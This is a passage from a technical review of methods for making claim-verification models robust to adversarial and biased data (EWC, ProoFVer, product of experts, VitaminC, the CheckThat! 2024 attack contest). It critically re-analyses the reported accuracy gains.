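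Accuracy on the original dataset can also fall when no label is missing. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Mitigating the Diminishing Effect of Elastic Weight Consolidation*, trained BERT on the inference dataset MNLI and then on FEVER. Both datasets have three labels, but BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.9% to 74.9%. The second round of training used all of FEVER, which gave far more opportunity to overwrite what BERT had learned than training on 708 pairs would.

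Adding a few hundred FEVER claims labelled "not enough info" to the Symmetric pairs, which lack that label, would show how much of the forgetting comes from its absence. Thorne and Vlachos instead limited how far fine-tuning could change the verifier.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) for networks that learn several tasks one after another. A large network can usually do a task equally well with many different settings of its parameters. There is a good chance, then, that a setting close to the old one also works for the new task. EWC looks for such a setting by minimizing

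L<sub>new</sub>(θ) + sum over all parameters *i* of (λ/2) · F<sub>i</sub> · (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub><sup>old</sup>)²

L<sub>new</sub> is the ordinary loss on the new data, here the Symmetric pairs. θ<sub>i</sub> is the current value of a parameter, and θ<sub>i</sub><sup>old</sup> is its value at the end of FEVER training. The difference is squared, so moving a parameter twice as far quadruples its penalty. F<sub>i</sub> estimates how much the old task depends on the parameter, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

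Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring on each parameter that pulls it back to its old value, with F<sub>i</sub> as the spring's stiffness. To estimate F<sub>i</sub>, Thorne and Vlachos ran the verifier on 2,000 examples from its original training data. For each example they computed the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the parameter would affect the loss, and then averaged the squared gradients.

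Suppose λ is 1 and fine-tuning changes two parameters by 0.2 each. If F is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the first change adds 0.2 to the loss and the second adds only 0.002. Fine-tuning will therefore mostly change parameters that hardly affect performance on FEVER.

Setting every F<sub>i</sub> to 1 gives L2 regularization, which protects all parameters equally. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' experiments with images of handwritten digits, this left the network too little freedom to learn the new task. BERT, by contrast, learned the Symmetric pairs well with L2 but still forgot almost as much of FEVER as it did without any penalty. One possible reason is that Thorne and Vlachos chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy on the Symmetric tuning pairs, which doesn't measure how much of FEVER a verifier retains.

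With EWC, BERT scored 3.4 points higher on FEVER than with plain fine-tuning, but 2 points lower on the Symmetric set. When Thorne and Vlachos varied the settings, verifiers trained with EWC lost less accuracy on FEVER for the same gain on the Symmetric set. Even with EWC, though, BERT scored 4.7 points lower on FEVER than it had before fine-tuning.

EWC is also easy to misuse, because it can easily seem not to work at ordinary values of λ. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi found that it had no effect on BERT until λ reached about 100,000, and that it worked best at 10 million. The F<sub>i</sub> values are tiny because they come from squaring gradients that are already close to zero at the end of training. About 86% of the nonzero values were below one ten-billionth. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi got similar results with λ at 1 by replacing the squares with absolute values.

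Mixing the two datasets works better than EWC when the old data are still available. After training on MNLI and then FEVER, BERT scored 74.9% on MNLI without EWC and 79.3% with it. Training on both datasets at once gave 83.9%, as high as training on MNLI alone, and the FEVER score was only 0.4 points lower than with plain sequential training. EWC makes more sense when the original data are gone or when training from the beginning would take too much compute.

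### Verdicts read from a proof

All these verifiers are classifiers that assign a label directly from the text. In *ProoFVer*, Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021) instead trained the text generator BART to write a short proof, which fixed rules then turn into a verdict.

BART matches each phrase of the claim in turn with one from the evidence, or marks it as unmatched, and gives the logical relation between the two. Three simple cases show how this leads to each label if the rest of the claim matches the evidence.

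| Phrase in the claim | Phrase in the evidence | Relation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is a soccer team" | "is a professional association football club" | The evidence implies the claim | Supported |
| "short story" | "novel" | Nothing can be both | Refuted |
| "feeds" (visitors to a castle) | "attracting" | Unrelated | Not enough information |

For about 2.6% of FEVER's claims, the researchers chose the relations in the training proofs by hand. For the rest, a program built the proofs using a dictionary, a list of paraphrases, the knowledge base Wikidata, and records of how FEVER's annotators had altered each claim. When the system had to find its own evidence, its accuracy on FEVER claims was 80.2% with those records and 58.3% without them.

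Krishna and colleagues compared ProoFVer with KGAT and CorefBERT, two classifiers that combine several sentences of evidence. They gave all three models the correct evidence and tested them before and after fine-tuning on the Symmetric set's tuning pairs.

| Verifier | Symmetric set, before | After | FEVER, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | 81.7% | 85.9% | 89.1% | 86.4% |
| KGAT | 65.7% | 84.9% | 86.0% | 76.7% |
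| CorefBERT | 68.5% | 85.5% | 88.3% | 78.8% |

ProoFVer's 81.7% is more informative than any of the scores after fine-tuning because the model had not yet trained on any Symmetric pairs. The score is probably high because BART has to find a relation for every phrase, which makes it harder to judge the whole claim by one cue. BART could still pick a relation based on the claim's wording, but only one phrase at a time.

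Before fine-tuning, two of the three verifiers were 13 to 16 points behind the third, but afterward all three scored within a point of each other. Anyone who saw only the later scores would think they were equally good at using evidence.

However, ProoFVer's lead may be partly due to weak baselines. On the same 712 test pairs, Thorne and Vlachos report 78.3% for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier before fine-tuning and 91.0% after. The comparison is rough because the two papers trained their verifiers differently, but it suggests that ProoFVer's advantage over a good classifier is about 3 points, not 13. ProoFVer also had information that the classifiers lacked, including the annotators' records.

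ProoFVer lost 2.7 points on FEVER, while both classifiers lost more than 9, and this difference in forgetting is harder to dismiss. Krishna and colleagues think ProoFVer forgot less because it learns to produce a sequence of text rather than a label. Its fixed rules probably help too. A classifier can stop answering "not enough information" by lowering one score, whereas ProoFVer would have to change the relations it writes for many phrases.

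Adding an L2 penalty reduced the forgetting in all three verifiers, but KGAT lost most of its gain on Symmetric, where its score fell from 84.9% to 73.3%. It recovered only 3.3 points on FEVER.

Krishna and colleagues also report that ProoFVer scored 82.8% on 766 claims from the FEVER 2.0 adversarial set, about two claims better than the 82.5% they cite for a verifier trained on VitaminC. ProoFVer had first trained on 2,100 other claims from the same shared task, as well as on the Symmetric pairs. It was therefore tested on the kind of attack it had trained on, although they present the result as generalization. They give no score from before this training, so the gain from it is unknown.

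ProoFVer's errors suggest attacks that this training would not prevent. One claim was that the song "Hot Right Now" is "mistakenly attributed" to DJ Fresh. According to the evidence, the song is his, which refutes the claim, but ProoFVer labeled the claim "supported". Its proof used the same relations when the researchers removed the word "mistakenly". ProoFVer also mislabeled the claim that the series *Psych* is "neither a drama nor comedy", because the rules treated the two negations as canceling out.

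### A component for each attack

*DeSePtion* contributed much of the FEVER 2.0 adversarial set and also introduced a system to withstand its own attacks. It trained the system only on ordinary FEVER claims and relied on the system's design to handle the adversarial ones.

For claims that need facts from several pages, one component picks pages one at a time, so each choice can depend on the earlier ones. Another updates the verdict after every sentence of evidence and averages the results. The team wrote rules for dates. If a claim says that the Latvian Soviet Socialist Republic still belonged to the Soviet Union three years after 2009, the system calculates 2012, compares it with 1991 in the evidence and labels the claim "refuted".

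The table compares this system's label accuracy with that of a baseline the team built, which also used BERT. Both systems had to find their own evidence.

| Attack | Baseline | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts joined in one claim | 17.0% | 40.7% |
| An added detail that Wikipedia doesn't settle | 48.0% | 80.0% |
| A date expressed differently | 31.0% | 53.5% |
| An ambiguous name | 70.8% | 79.2% |
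| A word replaced by a similar one | 33.3% | 29.8% |
| Facts from several pages | 55.8% | 33.7% |
| Dates of several events compared | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The date rules clearly helped with the simple date claims. The changes for ambiguous names and replaced words are small enough to be chance.

The rise from 48% to 80% is harder to judge. Every claim with an unsettled detail is labeled "not enough information", so a system that gave this answer more often would also score higher.

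Judging a component only by its immediate purpose can be misleading, as the results for claims that need facts from several pages show. The new system found the right evidence for 45% of these claims, compared with 29% for the baseline, but its label accuracy was 22 points lower. The team suspects that the system had learned something about the typical claims or labels in FEVER instead of how claims relate to evidence.

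Both systems failed on claims that required comparing the dates of several events. One such claim is that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup was born before the tournament first took place. The new system found the pages about the player, Bobby Orr, and the tournament, but could not work out that his birth in 1948 came before 1976. The date rules compare a date in the claim with one in the evidence, but here both dates are in the evidence.

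The new system found the right label and evidence for 36.6% of claims in the blind half of the FEVER 2.0 set, compared with 32.9% for the baseline. It also did slightly better on ordinary FEVER claims, so the added components did not cause the loss that fine-tuning often causes. But Papelo, a 2018 system built for claims that need only one piece of evidence, scored 37.3% on the adversarial claims. DeSePtion concedes that a system like this may need a new fix for each attack as attackers change their methods.

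In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues found only three defenses against attacks on claims. Together, these defenses address 10 of the 38 published attacks, and DeSePtion accounts for seven of the ten. DeSePtion's label accuracy did not improve on three of those seven, so the survey's count overstates how many attacks the defenses stop.

### Training on worst-case word vectors

The survey's overview includes no defense that trains a verifier on worst-case changes to its word vectors, which would require no written attacks. The survey excludes work on natural language inference and general text classification, so it doesn't show how well this method works on related tasks.

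Claim verification would offer many ways to test it, since 22 of the 38 attacks on claims change individual characters or words. Near-synonyms would be a natural start because DeSePtion's system got fewer than a third of those claims right. Typos may be a harder test because a misspelled word can break into different pieces, whose vectors differ by much more than the small changes the verifier trained on.

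## Results on attacks the defenses were not built for

The Symmetric set tests the weakness that reweighting, product of experts (PoE) and contrastive data are meant to correct. Several researchers also tried these methods on held-out attacks, where the gains were mostly smaller and harder to explain.

### Three defenses on three test sets

Lee and colleagues compared CrossAug, reweighting and PoE under the same conditions. They trained a three-label BERT verifier five times with each method and tested it on the Symmetric set, the FEVER 2.0 adversarial set and Fool Me Twice (FM2). The table gives average accuracy, with the change in points from ordinary training in parentheses.

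| Training method | Symmetric set | FEVER 2.0 adversarial set | FM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on FEVER | 58.8% | 49.7% | 40.8% |
| Word swaps and synonyms | 58.6% (−0.2) | 51.4% (+1.8) | 41.2% (+0.4) |
| Paraphrased claims | 59.0% (+0.3) | 52.5% (+2.9) | 40.6% (−0.2) |
| Reweighting | 61.9% (+3.1) | 49.9% (+0.3) | 43.8% (+3.0) |
| PoE | 65.3% (+6.5) | 51.1% (+1.4) | 46.7% (+5.9) |
| CrossAug | 68.9% (+10.1) | 51.8% (+2.1) | 44.2% (+3.4) |

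All three defenses helped much less with the FEVER 2.0 claims than with the Symmetric pairs. Plain paraphrasing, which had almost no effect on the Symmetric set, did better on the FEVER 2.0 claims than any of the defenses. Adding CrossAug's new claims alone raised the Symmetric score by only 2.2 points, but it raised the FEVER 2.0 score by 2.3, slightly more than the full method did. The FEVER 2.0 gains seem to have had little to do with claim-only cues. Perhaps BERT benefited from training on sentences that FEVER's annotators would not have written.

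The methods also differ by only a few claims on this set. Xu and colleagues used a version with 766 claims, 364 supported and 402 refuted. If Lee and colleagues used the same version, CrossAug's gain amounts to about 16 claims. A verifier that labeled every claim "refuted" would score 52.5%, as high as the best method in the table.

The FM2 results look better for the defenses. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, PoE's gain on FM2 was 90% of its gain on the Symmetric set. PoE's original paper, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, reported a larger Symmetric gain of 9.8 points, and the FM2 gain is only 60% of that.

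Even so, every FM2 score in the table is poor. About 51% of the development claims are supported, so a verifier that always answered "supported" would beat all six methods. BERT scored much higher, 78.1%, after training on FM2 itself.

### Whether the FM2 gain comes from avoiding one label

Eisenschlos and colleagues did not let players write claims that the evidence leaves undecided, so "Not enough information" is always a wrong answer on FM2, and a verifier that gives it can score below 50%. If BERT gave this answer for 18% of the claims and guessed on the rest, it would score 41%, about the same as the untreated verifier. If PoE reduced the share to 7%, the score would rise to 46.5%, almost exactly what PoE achieved, even though BERT would be no better at telling supported claims from refuted ones.

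Lee and colleagues don't report how often each verifier answered "not enough information", but the training data give a reason to suspect that the defenses made this answer rarer. They describe 2,427 pairs as 1% of their training data, which implies a total of about 243,000. Xu and colleagues count 100,570 supported and 41,850 refuted pairs among FEVER training pairs with a single piece of evidence. If both groups started from the same pairs, the remaining 100,000 or so, about 41% of the total, were labeled "not enough information".

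Each method that gained on FM2 probably weakened the influence of this large share:

- CrossAug adds only supported and refuted pairs, which lowers the share to about 26%.
- In PoE, the claim-only model learns how common each label is along with the cues, so the verifier has less reason to learn it.
- Reweighting pushes the labels of each phrase toward equal shares.

Paraphrasing and word swaps copy each pair with its label, so the share stays at 41%. Neither changed the FM2 score by more than half a point.

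The other explanation is that FEVER's claim-only cues mislead a verifier on FM2, and that the defenses reduce its reliance on them. In FEVER, the phrases that best predict "refuted" include "did not" and "incapable of". Eisenschlos and colleagues found neither among the six best predictors in FM2, which start with "the second" and "is a" in the training data. A verifier that associates "did not" with "refuted" would therefore make mistakes on FM2 that a debiased one could avoid.

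FM2 has some cues of its own. A claim-only model scores 61.9% on it, 11 points better than always answering "supported", although *Explainable Fact-checking through Question Answering* (2021) considers that score low enough to describe the dataset as free of such biases. A verifier trained on FEVER could not have learned these cues, so debiasing can't remove them.

Both explanations predict gains for the three defenses and none for paraphrasing, so these scores can't distinguish between them, but counting how often each verifier gave each label would. Until someone does that count, it is safer to assume that some of the 5.9 points came from BERT giving one particular wrong answer less often.

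### The same defenses with two labels

Xu and colleagues trained their verifiers without any "not enough information" examples, so no method could raise its score by avoiding that answer. They tested on the FEVER 2.0 adversarial set, where BERT scored 61.9% after ordinary training, but not on FM2. The table compares the gains on FEVER 2.0 in the two experiments.

| Method | Gain with three labels (Lee and colleagues) | Gain with two labels (Xu and colleagues) |
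|---|---|---|
| Word swaps and synonyms | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| Reweighting | +0.3 | +2.6 |
| PoE | +1.4 | +5.3 |
| CrossAug | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| CLEVER | not tested | +6.4 |

The ranking is almost reversed. CrossAug's gain disappeared, which suggests its 2.1-point gain in the other experiment came from fewer "not enough information" answers. PoE and CLEVER, which both use a claim-only model, gained 5 to 6 points. They differ by about nine claims, which is less than PoE usually varies between training runs.

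In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues report that CLEVER gained around 10 points on adversarial claims. Xu and colleagues' own table shows a rise from 61.9% to 68.3%, or 6.4 points. The survey's figure appears to be the relative improvement, which Xu and colleagues list as 10.35%.

A 6-point gain on attacks a method was not built for would be good evidence that debiasing can make a verifier harder to fool in general, but the gain has at least two other possible explanations.

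About 71% of the two-label training pairs are supported, compared with 48% of the test claims, so an ordinary verifier may answer "supported" too readily. CLEVER subtracts this tendency along with the cues in the claim alone, and PoE keeps much of it out of the verifier. Suppose BERT got 90% of the supported claims right but only 37% of the refuted ones, or 62% overall. If its scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, raising the score required to answer "supported" would bring both figures to 68%. Overall accuracy would rise by 6 points even though BERT had become no better at comparing claims with evidence.

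CrossAug offers a partial check on whether label balance was the main reason for the gains. At least two thirds of its new pairs are refuted, enough to raise the refuted share of the two-label training data from 29% to about half. If balance were the main reason, CrossAug should have gained too.

The other possibility is that the test was not entirely held out. Some of Thorne and Vlachos's rule-based attacks add a negation to a supported claim. Liu and colleagues list CLEVER as a defense against these rule-based attacks, though they add that it does not tackle them directly. If some of the 766 claims were made by adding a negation, a verifier that ignores claim-only cues was built for those claims. Xu and colleagues don't break down their results by type of attack, so we can't tell whether CLEVER also helped with claims that join several facts.

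The results for PoE and CLEVER are still the best evidence that reducing reliance on claim-only cues helps on a test other than the Symmetric set. Xu and colleagues also report that CLEVER improved the FEVER 2.0 score of KGAT, a verifier with a different design from BERT. But the best verifier in this comparison got almost a third of the claims wrong, even though it had only two labels to choose from and was given the right evidence.

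### Changing the training data

Replacing FEVER as the training data produced larger gains. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay trained the same model on different datasets and tested it on three kinds of attack. The table below gives the results for their smaller ALBERT model, with accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims in the last column.

| Training data | FEVER 2.0 adversarial set | Triggers set | ANLI | FEVER |
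|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 62.0% | 3.3% | 32.9% | 95.1% |
| MNLI | 49.6% | 68.8% | 30.6% | 65.7% |
| FEVER and MNLI | 64.0% | 38.7% | 30.6% | 95.6% |
| VitaminC | 71.4% | 86.7% | 37.3% | 74.6% |
| VitaminC and FEVER | 68.8% | 72.0% | 38.5% | 94.2% |

Training on VitaminC instead of FEVER raised accuracy on the FEVER 2.0 claims by 9.4 points. Relatively few of VitaminC's training pairs, about 14%, are labeled "not enough information", so the model could again have benefited from choosing that answer less often. But increasing VitaminC's share of the training data also helped with these claims when the data contained only supported and refuted pairs, so most of the gain probably reflects better use of the evidence.

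Replacing FEVER altogether as training data lowered accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims from 95.1% to 74.6%. Training on both datasets avoided nearly all of this loss and kept 6.8 of the 9.4 points gained, so it is more useful for anyone who needs to verify both kinds of claim.

#### The Triggers set

ALBERT scored 3.3% on Triggers, which is about 6 claims out of 186. Failure to understand the claims can't explain a score this low, since a verifier with no understanding would get about a third of them right. ALBERT must have reacted to the trigger words as Atanasova and colleagues intended.

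The trigger words were chosen by probing a verifier trained on FEVER. A model trained on other data has different weaknesses, so it may be unaffected by these words without being harder to fool in general. Consistent with this, ALBERT trained only on MNLI got 68.8% of the Triggers claims right but scored below 50% on the FEVER 2.0 set. A fair test of VitaminC would use new trigger words found by probing a verifier trained on VitaminC.

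The set is also so small that a 5-point difference is only about nine claims. The gap between 3.3% and 86.7% is much too large to be chance, but it reflects what the attack targeted more than the verifier's reading comprehension.

#### FEVER as a source of the weakness

These comparisons keep the model the same and change only the training data, so they can show how much of the weakness comes from FEVER. For trigger words, most of it does. Adding FEVER to MNLI lowered the Triggers score from 68.8% to 38.7%, or by about 56 claims, and adding it to VitaminC lowered the score from 86.7% to 72.0%. In both cases the model did worse despite being trained on more data and more claims like those in the test.

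Results on the FEVER 2.0 set are more mixed. Adding FEVER to VitaminC lowered the score by 2.6 points, but adding it to MNLI raised the score by more than 14. Training on FEVER evidently teaches a verifier something it needs for these claims, such as what claims about Wikipedia pages look like, but also habits that attackers can exploit. A third of VitaminC's pairs are based on FEVER, so VitaminC's advantage can't come just from leaving FEVER out.

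Another experiment suggests that training a verifier on one kind of attack may not protect it against others. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay added ANLI to FEVER's training data for a larger ALBERT model. ANLI's attacks are of a different kind from those in the FEVER 2.0 and Triggers test sets. Accuracy rose from 87% to 91% on the Symmetric set, but it stayed at about 73% on the FEVER 2.0 claims and rose only from 33% to 34% on the Triggers set. Training the same model on VitaminC gave 82.5% on FEVER 2.0 and 67.2% on Triggers.

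#### ANLI

Training on VitaminC helped least on ANLI, the test least like FEVER. The smaller ALBERT model's accuracy rose from 32.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give, to 37.3%. The larger model's accuracy rose from 36.0% to 42.7%.

Part of this gain may again come from which models the attack targeted. ANLI's writers targeted models trained on natural language inference data and FEVER, not models trained on VitaminC. Models trained on the same data as the targets would be expected to do especially badly, and ALBERT's score after training on MNLI was slightly below chance.

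ANLI is hard even for a model that trains on it. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on 163,000 ANLI examples, and it got only 49.1% of new examples right. A verifier may therefore have learned something from VitaminC even if it scores low on ANLI, but there is no sign that VitaminC made ALBERT much better at inference in general.

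### One defense against several shortcuts

Natural language inference has many more tests of this kind than claim verification, so it is a good place to see whether curing one weakness helps with others. Liu, Zheng and colleagues looked at three shortcuts that a BERT model trained on MNLI might use:

- **Word overlap:** assuming that the first sentence implies the second if they share most of their words.
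- **The second sentence alone:** predicting the label without the first sentence, as a claim-only model does without the evidence.
- **Length:** using the lengths of the two sentences.

For each of the three shortcuts, they used PoE with a weak model that could rely only on that shortcut. They trained two of these weak models themselves and took the word-overlap model from earlier work. They also combined all three weak models in a single product. Separately, they debiased three models by reweighting, one for each shortcut, and combined those models' predictions.

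The table shows the change in accuracy on seven tests. HANS tests whether a model relies on word overlap, using pairs such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge", which share nearly all their words but mean different things.

| Test | Untreated BERT | PoE, overlap | PoE, second sentence | PoE, length | PoE, all three | Three models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
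| HANS | 63.8% | +7.2 | 0.0 | −4.3 | −2.3 | +8.7 |
| Pairs that a second-sentence model gets wrong | 72.2% | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| Pairs with misleading phrases | 73.9% | −3.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −3.5 | 0.0 |
| Pairs whose individual words mislead | 65.4% | −1.2 | +3.5 | +1.5 | +3.5 | −0.5 |
| Antonyms and related words | 85.6% | +2.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Sentences in reverse order | 82.6% | −0.9 | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
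| Mismatched lengths | 82.2% | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.5 | −2.3 | +0.9 |

No single version of PoE improved results on every test. Debiasing against word overlap greatly improved results on HANS, which tests for that bias, but lowered five of the other six scores. Debiasing against length slightly improved results on the length test but made BERT worse on HANS.

The column for the second sentence matters most for claim verification because it covers the shortcut that claim-only PoE addresses. PoE did not help on the two tests aimed most directly at that shortcut, and reweighting helped by less than 1 point. PoE did improve accuracy by 3.5 points on pairs with misleading individual words. Claim-only PoE has done better on the Symmetric set, possibly because FEVER's cues are stronger, but it would be risky to assume that it also protects a verifier against shortcuts such as word overlap.

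Multiplying the three weak models together turned the gain on HANS into a loss, perhaps because the length model had already lowered that score on its own. Reweighting has a similar problem when the weights are multiplied. If each weak model gives the correct label of an example a probability of 60%, each weight is 0.4, and multiplying the three reduces the example's influence to about 6%. Reweighting for all three shortcuts in this way reduced accuracy on HANS to 54.6%.

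Combining three separately trained models worked much better. The combination beat BERT on five of the tests, matched it on one and scored half a point lower on the other. But it requires running three models for every prediction, and combining models often helps even without debiasing. Liu, Zheng and colleagues did not compare it with a combination of three ordinary BERT models, so some of the smaller gains may come entirely from combining models rather than from debiasing.

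Paraphrasing again did well. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues doubled the training data by paraphrasing the second sentences, accuracy on HANS rose by 2.7 points and fell by no more than 0.1 points on any other adversarial test. Accuracy on two general-purpose tests fell by 1.1 points each. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the average slightly, possibly because only 82% of those examples still had the right label, compared with 93% of the paraphrases. Paraphrasing doesn't target any particular shortcut, which may be why it brings small gains on many tests but no large ones. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found no strategy that helped on every adversarial test.

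Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had more success with two shortcuts at once. When they used PoE only against cues in the second sentence, accuracy on HANS changed from 61.9% to 60.4%, less than the usual variation between runs. When they added a weak model for word overlap and sentence structure, accuracy rose to 68.0%. The gain on the "hard" part of MNLI, which contains the examples that a model shown only the second sentence gets wrong, was 1.1 points with both shortcuts covered, compared with 1.7 when PoE covered only the second-sentence cues. So PoE can handle two weaknesses together, but researchers have to know about both and build a weak model for each, because it did not protect against the one they left out.

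### Transfer to other inference datasets

A debiased model might also do better on ordinary data from other sources, where the cues in its training data no longer hold. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on 12 other datasets, including science questions, pairs of duplicate questions and sentences about the meaning of pronouns.

PoE raised accuracy on ten of the 12 datasets and lowered it on the other two, both versions of MNLI. The researchers had expected no improvement on MNLI because it contains much the same cues as SNLI. The average change was 0.8 points. The two largest gains were 3.8 points on the science questions and 2.6 points on a dataset about the roles that people and things play in an event. No other gain exceeded 0.8 points. Debiased focal loss, the researchers' other method, averaged a similar 1.0 points, with gains spread more evenly.

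The direction of the results is encouraging, but the comparison favors the defenses. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose the strength of the debiasing separately for each dataset by trying seven settings on its development data, while ordinary training had no such setting to adjust. Picking the best of seven could by itself produce a gain of half a point, so only the larger gains are good evidence. Someone defending a verifier against an unknown attack would have no such development data for choosing a setting.

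### New attacks on an adversarially trained verifier

All the attacks so far were fixed sets of examples, but a real attacker can keep changing a claim until the verifier gives the wrong answer. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that allowed this. One of its targets was an adversarially trained RoBERTa.

The organizers trained RoBERTa for one pass on ordinary examples. They then ran BERT-ATTACK, which replaces important words with ones suggested by a language model, on the training data. They trained RoBERTa for another pass on the ordinary examples together with the successful attacks. Six teams had a week to adapt their own attacks to this model and could query it as often as they liked.

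For the fact-checking task, one of five in the contest, the teams altered 405 examples from FEVER, each a claim with evidence, labeled supported or refuted. An attack succeeded if the model changed its answer. The organizers and teams also checked whether 100 of each team's successful attacks on RoBERTa preserved the text's meaning. The last column multiplies the success rate on RoBERTa by the share of checked attacks that preserved meaning, to estimate how often an attack worked without changing the meaning.

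| Attack | BERT changed its answer | RoBERTa changed its answer | Meaning preserved | Successful with same meaning (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 100% | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| Palöri | 98% | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| MMU_NLP | 73% | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 97% | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 77% | 79% | not checked | unknown |

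Four teams changed RoBERTa's answer every time, but three of them mostly did so by changing the meaning. A good verifier should change its answer if an attacker replaces 1990 with 1991. Because the automatic scores count such cases as successful attacks, they greatly overstate how vulnerable the model was to those three teams.

The other three teams' attacks are a more serious problem. TurQUaz split words with spaces and replaced letters with look-alikes, MMU_NLP combined look-alikes with word substitutions, and SINAI used only look-alikes. By this estimate, they fooled RoBERTa on between half and two thirds of the examples with text that people judged to mean the same as the original. Some of TurQUaz's other changes produced nonsense, which a reader would probably notice.

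RoBERTa had trained on word substitutions, so attacks that change characters are mostly held out. But it also failed against BERT-ATTACK, the very program that had supplied its training examples. BERT-ATTACK changed RoBERTa's answer in 79% of cases, slightly more than for the undefended BERT. The program searches for new substitutions against each model, so having learned the old ones was apparently of little use. (Some of these successes may have changed the meaning too.)

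Adversarial training seems to have helped more in other tasks. In propaganda detection, BERT-ATTACK succeeded against BERT in 70% of cases and against RoBERTa in 32%. In judging the political bias of news articles, the rates were 96% and 67%. Fact-checking may be harder to defend because a single word can decide the label. A model that judges writing style can learn to ignore small changes, but a claim verifier has to distinguish 1990 from 1991.

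In the contest, a verifier given this kind of adversarial training was still easy to fool for attackers who could keep trying. The results can't show how much the training helped, because no team attacked an ordinary RoBERTa. SINAI's success rate fell from 97% against BERT to 50% against the adversarially trained RoBERTa, but much of that drop could be due to differences in how the two models break unfamiliar characters into pieces.

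### How many attacks have a defense

Liu and colleagues counted 53 published attacks on fact-checking systems and found defenses for 13 of them.

| What the attack changes | Published attacks | Attacks with a defense |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | 38 | 10 |
| The evidence | 13 | 2 |
| Both, as new claim-evidence pairs | 2 | 1 |

The defenses are concentrated on one attack. The survey lists eight methods for Symmetric pairs, including reweighting, PoE, focal loss, CrossAug and CLEVER, but none for 28 of the attacks on claims. One of the hardest attacks, which requires a verifier to compare the sizes of places, is among those without a defense.

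The count of 13 is generous in that it includes every attack for which someone has proposed a defense, even if the defense doesn't work well. It includes three of the ten attacks on claims because of CLEVER and the rest because of DeSePtion, even though DeSePtion brought no improvement on three of those.

The count may be too low in another way. It leaves out VitaminC, although training on that dataset brought one of the largest gains on the FEVER 2.0 claims. Some verifiers may also withstand attacks that have no published defense, since most researchers have tested their defenses on only two or three sets. For most of the 38 attacks on claims, nobody has reported whether reweighting, PoE or contrastive training makes a difference.

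## What debiased verifiers still rely on, and how far the test sets can be trusted

A debiased verifier may do better on the Symmetric set because it no longer detects claim-only cues, or because it still detects them but gives them less weight. It's impossible to tell which from accuracy alone. Researchers have therefore examined the internals of debiased verifiers, and the cues were usually at least as easy to find there as they were before debiasing.

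### Reading a cue from a verifier's internal vector

BERT turns a claim and its evidence into a single vector, and a final layer turns that vector into a label. In probing, researchers leave the verifier unchanged and train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some other property of the text from the same vector. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains information about that property.

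*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) probed verifiers trained on FEVER and models trained on two natural language inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI. On FEVER, the probe predicted whether a claim contained any of 27 negative words, such as "not", "never" and words ending in "n't". Half of the claims contained one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

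They also measured how easily the probe could learn this. Suppose someone has to send the yes-or-no answers for all 19,874 training examples. Without the vectors, this takes one bit per example. With them, the receiver's probe can predict many answers, so the message can be shorter:

compression = bits needed without the vectors / bits needed with the vectors

A value of 1 means that the vectors don't help. The table gives averages over five training runs.

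| BERT verifier | Compression | Probe accuracy | Symmetric set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on FEVER | 1.64 | 71.0% | not tested |
| Ordinary training | 2.97 | 85.0% | 56.0% |
| PoE, claim-only model | 3.00 | 87.9% | 61.9% |
| Focal loss, claim-only model | 3.04 | 87.6% | 62.1% |
| Confidence regularization | 3.03 | 87.5% | 56.2% |
| Focal loss, very small BERT as weak model | 3.31 | 87.7% | 62.2% |

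Most of the increase came from ordinary training on FEVER. All seven debiased verifiers scored higher than the ordinary one on both measures, but often only slightly. The two methods that use a claim-only model raised compression by only 0.03 and 0.07, less than the 0.10 by which the ordinary verifier's compression typically varied between runs.

The effect was much larger for word overlap in models trained on MNLI, where compression rose from 3.2 to between 3.6 and 4.9. Strengthening the focal loss made overlap even easier to detect. Mendelson and Belinkov also report that the methods with the largest gains on challenge sets tended to make shortcuts easiest to detect. On FEVER, however, the correlation was only 0.29 across seven models, which could easily be chance.

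The FEVER probe also misses some of the known cues. Its word list includes the "not" in "did not" but none of the words in "failed to", "yet to" or "refused to", which were among the strongest signs of a refuted claim.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) repeated the FEVER probe in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* and found a change in the same direction. Compression was 2.57 after ordinary training, 2.68 after reweighting with a weak model and 2.77 after PoE. They then designed a training method to make the cues harder to read. It pulls together the vectors of examples with the same label, favoring examples where the usual cue points to the wrong label, and pushes apart the vectors of examples that a weak model represents similarly but that have different labels.

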